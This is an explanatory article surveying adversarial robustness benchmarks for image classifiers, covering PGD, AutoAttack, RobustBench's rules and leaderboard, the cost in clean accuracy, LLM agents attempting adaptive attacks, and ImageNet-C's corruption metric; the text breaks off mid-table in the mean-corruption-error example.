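# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for image classification, and whether their leaderboards capture real-world robustness

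## What a robustness benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until it labels example images correctly. A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when someone alters the images to cause errors, when the images degrade, or when they come from a new setting. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and training methods, often on a public leaderboard.

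Two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout the field. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet, which is far larger, dates from 2009. From 2010 it was the basis of a yearly contest that drew more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). ImageNet's most commonly used subset covers 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million training images (Hugging Face, *imagenet 1k*). The ImageNet website lists 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class, which usually serve as the test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly.

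### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

A network that classifies unaltered images accurately can still fail when those images are changed slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. For every network and every picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a network labelled several slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise does much less harm. When they added enough noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, while optimised changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Theorists are still studying the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from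 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in the convolutional networks long standard in image recognition.

To define the thing exactly, write an image as a list of numbers $x$, its correct label as $y$, and the classifier as $f$. A change $\delta$ produces an adversarial example $x+\delta$ when

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon .$$

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The pixel values must also stay within the range that an image file allows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budget is based on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. The norm is therefore a fairly crude stand-in for a human judgement.

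Budgets usually look like 8/255. A digital image typically stores each colour value (red, green and blue for every pixel) as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible step is then 1/255. Under the l-infinity norm, which counts only the largest single change, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most eight steps. A red value of 120 could end anywhere from 112 to 128. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A grey image of four pixels is enough to see the difference (in steps of 1/255):

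| | Pixel values | l-infinity size | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200, 50 | – | – |
| Small change everywhere | 108, 142, 208, 42 | 8 | 16 |
| One larger change | 116, 150, 200, 50 | 16 | 16 |

An l2 budget limits the overall size of a change to an image, while an l-infinity budget limits the change to each colour value. The same l-infinity budget therefore permits a larger l2 change in a larger image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard for attacks limited in these ways, uses budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for l-infinity on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could shift one value by half its range, or every value by slightly more than 2/255. Shifting every value by 8/255, as the l-infinity budget permits, gives an l2 size of about 1.74,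 more than three times the l2 budget.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why changing pixels by eight steps, or even one, can affect a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The l-infinity size of the change is $\varepsilon$ however large the image, but the shift in the total grows with the number of input values. With random noise, the positive and negative shifts mostly cancel. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them, and it reports changing an ImageNet network's answer by altering the image by about the smallest step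 in an 8-bit image.

### Robust accuracy and the attacks behind it

A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, what they may change, and what they know. The attacker may want any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a specific one. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper that looks back on this literature, notes that white-box testing became the norm because it allows the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues add a reason from cryptography, which is that a defence should hold up even if its design leaks.

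Given a threat model, the quantity of interest is a worst case. An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change, and for $N$ test images the ideal robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A single bad $\delta$ is enough to lose the image.

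Nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every allowed change to an image. At 8/255, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so one image has up to $17^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Benchmarks run attacks instead. An attack that finds a change that fools the classifier proves that the image is not robust, but an attack may fail either because no such change exists or because the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their leaderboard because these bounds often fall far below a model's real robustness.

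The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and on the gradient, which shows for each colour value the direction in which the loss rises. In the l-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular, the procedure runs as follows:

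1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the valid range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

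Goodfellow and his co-authors had earlier used a version with a single step, the fast gradient sign method.

The same machinery serves for defence. In adversarial training, the training procedure attacks each batch of images with the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem nested inside another,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

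with the attacker maximising the loss $L$ on the inside and the trainer choosing parameters $\theta$ on the outside. For CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Seven extra gradient computations per update make training several times slower, and there is a price in clean accuracy too: a wide network that they trained on ordinary images reached 95.2%, against 87.3% for their adversarially trained one. In their tests on handwritten digits, networks that were too small gave up altogether and predicted the same class for every image.

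Their results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also make a good lesson in reading robustness scores. The network and the budget are the same in every attacked row:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | White-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
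| 7 steps, worked out on an independently trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, worked out on a copy trained only on ordinary images | Black-box | 86.0% |

Reporting only the last row would make the network look nearly immune, and even 45.8% was not the lowest accuracy that attacks could produce. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, whose published robust accuracy was by then 47.04%, and reduced it to 44.04%. That correction is small by the standards of the field. Another defence in their study had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. It classified 89.48% of images correctly under one gradient attack, but 0.00% under their full set of attacks.

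### Four properties that share one name

So far, "robustness" has meant resistance to an attacker. The literature also uses the word for at least three other things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

Common corruptions are degradations that no attacker chose, such as blur, noise and compression. The tester applies each corruption at several levels of severity and reports the mean accuracy. This average is much easier to compute than worst-case accuracy, but it can miss rare failures that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. A worst-case guarantee can also miss common corruptions. Heavy fog changes pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee within that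 limit does not cover it.

In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unedited but differ from the training images because someone collected them at another time, from another source or by another procedure. CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, is an example. There is no $\varepsilon$ to set, and the score is accuracy on the new images, which researchers compare with clean accuracy on the original test images.

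Detecting images from unknown classes differs from the other tests because the model has no correct label to choose, as when a classifier for ten classes of animals and vehicles is shown a photograph of a house number. Users want low confidence in such cases, so the test measures whether the model's confidence separates images of known classes from images of unknown ones. Better robustness to attacks does not necessarily improve this detection. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on pictures of house numbers and textures, and found that training for l-infinity robustness generally made detection worse than ordinary training did.

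"Real-world robustness" can reasonably mean resistance to attackers, to common corruptions or to natural shifts, and which of these matters depends on where the classifier is used. A wildlife camera has to handle bad weather and unfamiliar forests but not deliberate attacks, while a filter for prohibited images has to handle people trying to evade it. A deployed system may also need to detect unknown classes, but that is a separate ability from staying accurate as conditions change.

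Small-norm attacks do not exactly match any of these situations. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter has no reason to stop at eight steps per colour value, and often has no access to the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but defend it because they believe a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats. That is plausible, but they do not test it. Even if they are right, it only means that a low score indicates weakness against realistic threats. A high score could still mean little outside the benchmark, as Croce and colleagues warn about their own leaderboard.

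### The parts of a benchmark

Whatever kind of robustness it targets, a benchmark comes down to a handful of choices:

- the images, either an existing test set such as CIFAR-10's or a newly collected one;
- the perturbations, meaning one family or several (a natural shift needs none, since the new images are themselves the test);
- the strengths, such as $\varepsilon$ for an attack or severity levels for fog;
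- the rules for models, for instance whether a classifier may behave randomly or train on extra data;
- the score, which may be a worst case, an average or a comparison with clean accuracy;
- the ranking, if there is one, and the number that decides it.

Each choice can change which model ranks first, and researchers disagree about how to make them. Some want a single fixed test with strict rules, as in RobustBench, because otherwise a higher score could come from a weaker attack rather than a better model. Others want a wider range of tests, because a model can handle one kind of change well and another badly. Examples include the blurred and noisy pictures of ImageNet-C and the datasets and metrics that *Shift happens* (Zimmermann, Bitterwolf and colleagues, 2022) invited from outside contributors. A third group would first identify the attacks and conditions that deployed classifiers meet,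 then decide what to perturb and by how much.

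## The case for one fixed test: AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years, researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attacks that tested it, and many defences that looked strong in their own papers later failed against better attacks. By the time RobustBench appeared, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues complained that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

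Lack of guidance only partly explains why researchers overestimate their defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published detailed advice on testing in 2019, but researchers who tried to follow it still overestimated theirs. Croce and Hein attribute the problem to settings that researchers must tune by hand for each new defence. Authors also have little reason to keep tuning an attack that seems to be failing against their own work.

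Earlier attempts at a shared test also had problems. The RobustML website collected claims of robustness and relied on outsiders to attack them, but outsiders did so too rarely. Contests in 2017 and 2018 recorded only the best defences at their deadlines. DEEPSEC, another benchmark, averaged results over several attacks, so a weak attack could raise a model's score. Supporters of a fixed test concluded that the field needed one strong attack with no settings to tune, and rules excluding models that the attack cannot measure properly.

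### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. Two of them use Auto-PGD, an improved form of projected gradient descent. How well the ordinary version works depends heavily on its fixed step size, whereas Auto-PGD adjusts the size as it goes. With 100 iterations, it works like this:

1. Start with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move.
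2. At each iteration, step in the direction that raises the loss, then blend three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous one.
3. Check progress after 22 iterations, then after 41, 57 and 70, and at shorter intervals from there on.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has stalled and the last check left the step size alone.
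5. After halving, go back to the best image found so far and continue from there.

Auto-PGD's large early steps explore the permitted changes, and its small later steps refine the best candidate. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness.

The other weakness was the loss. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. If a three-class network gives logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first, its probability for that class is about 98%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but it brings this probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then rounds to zero,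 so the attack has no direction to follow, even though the network is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the example above it gives $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$. With the logits multiplied by 100 it gives $(600-1000)/(1000-200)$, which is again $-0.5$. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class overtakes the correct one.

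AutoAttack runs one Auto-PGD attack on cross-entropy and the other on a targeted version of the new loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. The denominator includes the fourth logit because, without it, the ratio would stay at exactly $-1$ whenever the target was the third-ranked class, and the attack would again have no gradient to follow.

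The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It also uses gradients, but of the logits instead of the loss, which helps it against some models with gradient masking. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

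AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, and each attack receives only the images that survived the ones before it. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Results for four CIFAR-10 defences from Croce and Hein's study, labelled here by technique, show why one attack is not enough. The budget was 8/255 or very slightly less:

| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
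|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The four attacks give similar results for adversarial training with unlabelled images but differ widely for the other models. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of the level-sets model from its clean value of 81.30%. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all model, so its accuracy stayed at the clean value of 79.28%. Averaging the four results for that model would give about 43%, more than twice the worst-case figure.

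The targeted ratio loss was the most dependable component in the study. On every model, it was less than 12 points worse than the best attack, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points worse. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one.

### RobustBench's rules

A strong attack is still not enough for a leaderboard, because a model can defeat standard attacks by making its gradients useless. RobustBench deals with this by restricting which models may enter. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

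- A model must have gradients that are generally not zero. Some defences round the input to a few coarse levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Testing them takes gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or an attack written for that particular defence.
- A model must give the same answer every time it sees the same image. If its answers vary, even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Randomness also adds noise to the attacker's measurements, whether the attack uses gradients or only queries.
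- A model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and testers usually need hand-made losses for each case.

Croce and Hein's results support the second condition. They also tested six randomised models, three of them at two budgets. For the other three, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs to cancel the noise. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. The condition still excludes some useful work, since randomness can help improve robustness and prove guarantees. Croce and colleagues accept that their rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

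The original leaderboards cover l-infinity attacks, l2 attacks and common corruptions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, though not in every combination. The attack leaderboards evaluate models with AutoAttack, and the corruption leaderboards use average accuracy. An entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. Without a copy, they may list the model temporarily and mark it as unverified. With the owners' permission, they keep many of the models in a public library, which they have used to study other properties, including accuracy under distribution shifts.

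AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. One warning sign is a black-box attack beating the white-box attacks, since extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker. On the k-winners-take-all model, the black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below what the other three attacks had reached. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added an automatic flag for any model whose score drops by more than 0.2 points when Square Attack runs after the gradient attacks. At the time of their paper, the k-winners-take-all model was the only one on the leaderboard with a flag.

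Flagged results need to be checked with an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The maintainers run some of these attacks themselves and invite outsiders to submit others. A separate leaderboard column gives each model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far. RobustBench is therefore less rigid than "one fixed test" suggests, because outside attacks can still lower a score even though the threat models and the standard attack are fixed.

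According to a 2020 copy of the FAQ on the RobustBench website, the maintainers started with Lp-bounded attacks, those limited by norms such as l-infinity and l2, because these were the best studied. They planned to add others. They also defended the choice on grounds other than security, saying that robustness to these attacks had proved useful for transfer learning (reusing a trained network on a new task) and for interpreting what networks learn. They praised adaptive attacks but called them very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. Croce and colleagues list candidates for later boards, including printed patches, several norms at once and corruptions chosen by an attacker.

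### The leaderboard in 2026

The newest public count comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who collected all 186 adversarially trained models from four RobustBench tracks. All four use l-infinity or l2 attacks, and none of the planned additions is among them. The last two columns below compare the robust models' clean accuracy with that of ordinary models, which had no adversarial training. The gaps are in percentage points:

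| Track | Models | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to ordinary model of same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
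| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, holds first place on all four tracks. It modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their average values. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, the winning network has the same design and size as one that had reached 73.71% robust accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

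Progress on that track has been slow. The best score was 65.87% in the 2020 copy of the website, so the record rose by less than ten points in about four years. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. That could mean that defences have stopped improving, researchers have moved to other problems, or newer defences do not fit the rules.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, a June 2026 preprint by Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, is an example of the last possibility. Their system adds random noise to an image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges, before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They report 74.32% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, for which they claim second place, and 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models, for which they claim third place overall. These ranks are consistent with the leaderboard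 scores of 75.28% and 73.71%, since 74.32% lies between them and 73.00% lies below both. But the system as described would not qualify for the leaderboard, because it adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image, which RobustBench's second rule forbids.

### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, but readers also need to know an ordinary model's accuracy to judge how much a defence reduces it. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity attacks classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its error rate is therefore 6.4% rather than 0.5%, nearly thirteen times as high.

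The best ordinary model is a harsh standard, however. On ImageNet it is CoCa, a large model trained on images and text together, so the gap of 17.88 points reflects differences in design and training data as well as the accuracy lost in making a model robust. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related design for another 94. With exact matches alone, the mean gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from older training recipes even where better recipes exist, which probably understates the gap.

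The gap in clean accuracy is also smaller at the top of the rankings. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity attacks trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on average, about half the gap for the whole track. On CIFAR-100, the top ten still trail by more than 21 points. Better defences have therefore narrowed this gap but not closed it, and a ranking by robust accuracy alone does not show its size.

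### Tuning a defence to the test

Anyone can download AutoAttack's four attacks, so an author could adjust a defence until they fail, without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues foresaw this danger and responded with a combination of entry rules, warning flags and outside attacks.

How well a fixed test works depends on the defence. For adversarially trained networks with usable gradients, outside attacks have found little that AutoAttack misses. In the published version of the leaderboard, they lowered the top entry's robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56% and the second entry's from 65.88% to 65.87%. Those attacks resemble AutoAttack's own, so a different approach might find more. Still, years of attacks on the same few models have converged on nearly the same numbers. The best two attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues differ by only 0.03 percentage points.

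The flag is less reliable for unusual defences. It detects only cases where a black-box attack beats the gradient attacks, so it would miss a defence that hindered both kinds of attack equally. Random noise can do this, which is another reason the entry rules ban randomised models.

AutoAttack's four attacks may not be the best possible set either. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-made combination with an automatic search, which uses AutoAttack's components as building blocks and aims for more successes in fewer steps. Croce and colleagues say they will adopt a new standard attack if it consistently beats AutoAttack with a similar amount of computation. The maintainers would then have to re-test old models to keep old and new scores comparable. Their library of stored models makes this feasible, and scattered papers had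 no such library.

### Defences that the rules leave out

RobustBench's winners are all variants of adversarial training, but some other defences try to detect attacked images and reject them, while others try to clean an image before classifying it. Diffusion purification tries to clean an image by adding random noise, then using an image-generating network to remove the noise in many small steps, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's change. Its randomness breaks RobustBench's second rule. A white-box attacker also has to carry gradients back through every step, and a mistake there produces a weak attack and a score that overstates the defence's robustness.

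Stalder and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack can matter when testing random defences. When they put their noise and filter in front of a small network without adversarial training, its accuracy was 36.5% under an ordinary l-infinity attack but only 18.9% under an attack that averages gradients over many random draws. Using only the first attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by a factor of nearly two. The difference was much smaller for their largest adversarially trained network, which scored 74.32% under the first attack and 73.00% under the second.

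The same paper also shows a drawback of the rules. Stalder and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for their own defence, designed to bypass some of its gradient masking, and tried it on two smaller networks. The preprocessor still improved robust accuracy. Their largest system also needed roughly a third of the training computation of the 73.71% model. They suspect that gradient masking explains part of the gain at larger budgets, and nobody independent has yet confirmed the rest. If the gain is real, the rules keep an improvement that takes little computation off the leaderboard. Supporters of the rules would answer that earlier random defences looked just as promising until somebody attacked them properly, and that caution seems justified given the six that Croce and Hein tested.

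### Attacked images that people also misread

Another objection is that every perturbation budget is based on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the correct label intact. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this assumption fails often enough to matter.

They set out to learn why CIFAR-10, a small and old dataset, remained unsolved under attack. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images from image-generating networks. Then they fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. With training images of perfect quality, their main formula is

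$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants that they estimated from their runs. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and $E$ is left. Converted into accuracy, that remainder corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

According to the formulas, earlier record holders had used networks too large for their training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as the previous 267-million-parameter record holder, beat it by about one point. A larger one trained on 500 million images reached the 73.71% already mentioned. But getting near the ceiling by size alone looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000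 high-end processors. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends the trend about a billion times beyond their largest training run, and they tested only one family of networks. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. Most of these had become ambiguous, but in 39% the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network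 got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The human study had only three participants, all from the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that people find some hard to classify even before an attack. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The basic finding is harder to dismiss, because anyone can look at an attacked picture labelled "horse" and see that it no longer shows one.

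Invalid images may also make a fixed test less fair to the best models than to weak ones. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, the share of invalid images at the same budget grows as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these images, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But AutoAttack produces different changes for each network, so a list of invalid images made from one model may not suit another.

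None of this invalidates the ranking yet, because the leading score of 75.28% is still well below 90% and most of the remaining errors are on images that people can recognize. But it does affect how to interpret the score, since a perfect score on this test would require a model to give answers that people would call wrong.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

The case for fixed rules depends largely on the claim that adaptive attacks take too much expert time to standardise. If software could design a good attack for each new defence, RobustBench could admit models that use randomness or purify their inputs, and test each with its own attack.

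Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how close language models had come to this. They narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 suitably varied defences with public code. The code for most of these would not run after a few hours of effort, often because it relied on outdated software, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, where the code is short and clean. An AI agent received each defence's description and code, and had to produce images that fooled the defence.

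An agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. A different agent did best on the real ones, breaking 21%, but it broke only 54% of the teaching versions. Agents that did well on neat exercises thus did not necessarily do well on messy research code. Even giving the agents the published paper that described how to break a defence did not help much. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking one of these implementations does not prove that the defence itself is broken, since some implementations may run with poor settings.

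These results date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming, so the 21% is best treated as a starting point rather than a measure of what current agents can do. Clean code made the task far easier, so RobustBench could help future agents by asking for tidy, runnable submissions.

A leaderboard could use automated adaptive attacks and still be as comparable as it is now. Any attack within the perturbation budget gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so scores from different attacks are comparable if equal effort went into attacking each model. AutoAttack guarantees equal effort by running the same procedure on every model, and an automated attacker could do so by using the same amount of computation on each. The attacker would also have to be about equally good at attacking every kind of defence, which the early agents were not.

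## The case for many corruptions: ImageNet-C and its successors

Most deployed cameras encounter blur, bad weather and heavy compression far more often than optimised noise, because attacks happen only where somebody wants a classifier to fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built what became the standard test for these corruptions. They cited speech recognition, where researchers focus on street noise and background chatter because these are always present and still cause errors. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, make the stronger claim that most real-world failures come from natural changes rather than attacks. They don't count failures, but the claim is plausible for any camera that nobody has a reason to fool.

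Supporters of this approach want a benchmark to sample many kinds of degradation. They also want researchers not to train on the test corruptions, since a model that has practised on fog may still fail on something new. Written as a formula, the average accuracy that such a benchmark estimates is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$, ideally as often as it occurs in the world.

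### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million test images.

| Category | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, data errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
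| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, enlarging small images, saving space |

Where possible, they also varied the corruption from image to image, so that each foggy picture, for example, has its own fog pattern. They released the corrupted images so that everyone tests on the same ones.

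A benchmark that uses a fixed set of images can still be run incorrectly. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected RobustBench's ImageNet corruption test, which had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. The correction changed the order of the top two models.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training on ImageNet, other data and other distortions. The test is meant to measure whether models can cope with distortions they have never seen, as people easily do with a new photo filter. The release includes four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation.

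The choice of corruptions is partly arbitrary. All 15 count equally towards the score, however often each occurs in practice, so noise and blur make up nearly half of it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes* (2019) criticises ImageNet-C for including three noises and four blurs but no occlusions (objects partly hidden behind others), shifts or rotations.

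### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older and weaker network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates:

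| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, AlexNet | 60% | 68% | 76% | 84% | 92% | 380 |
| Fog, new model | 36% | 44% | 56% | 68% | 81% | 285 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 46% | 50% | 56% | 64% | 74% | 290 |
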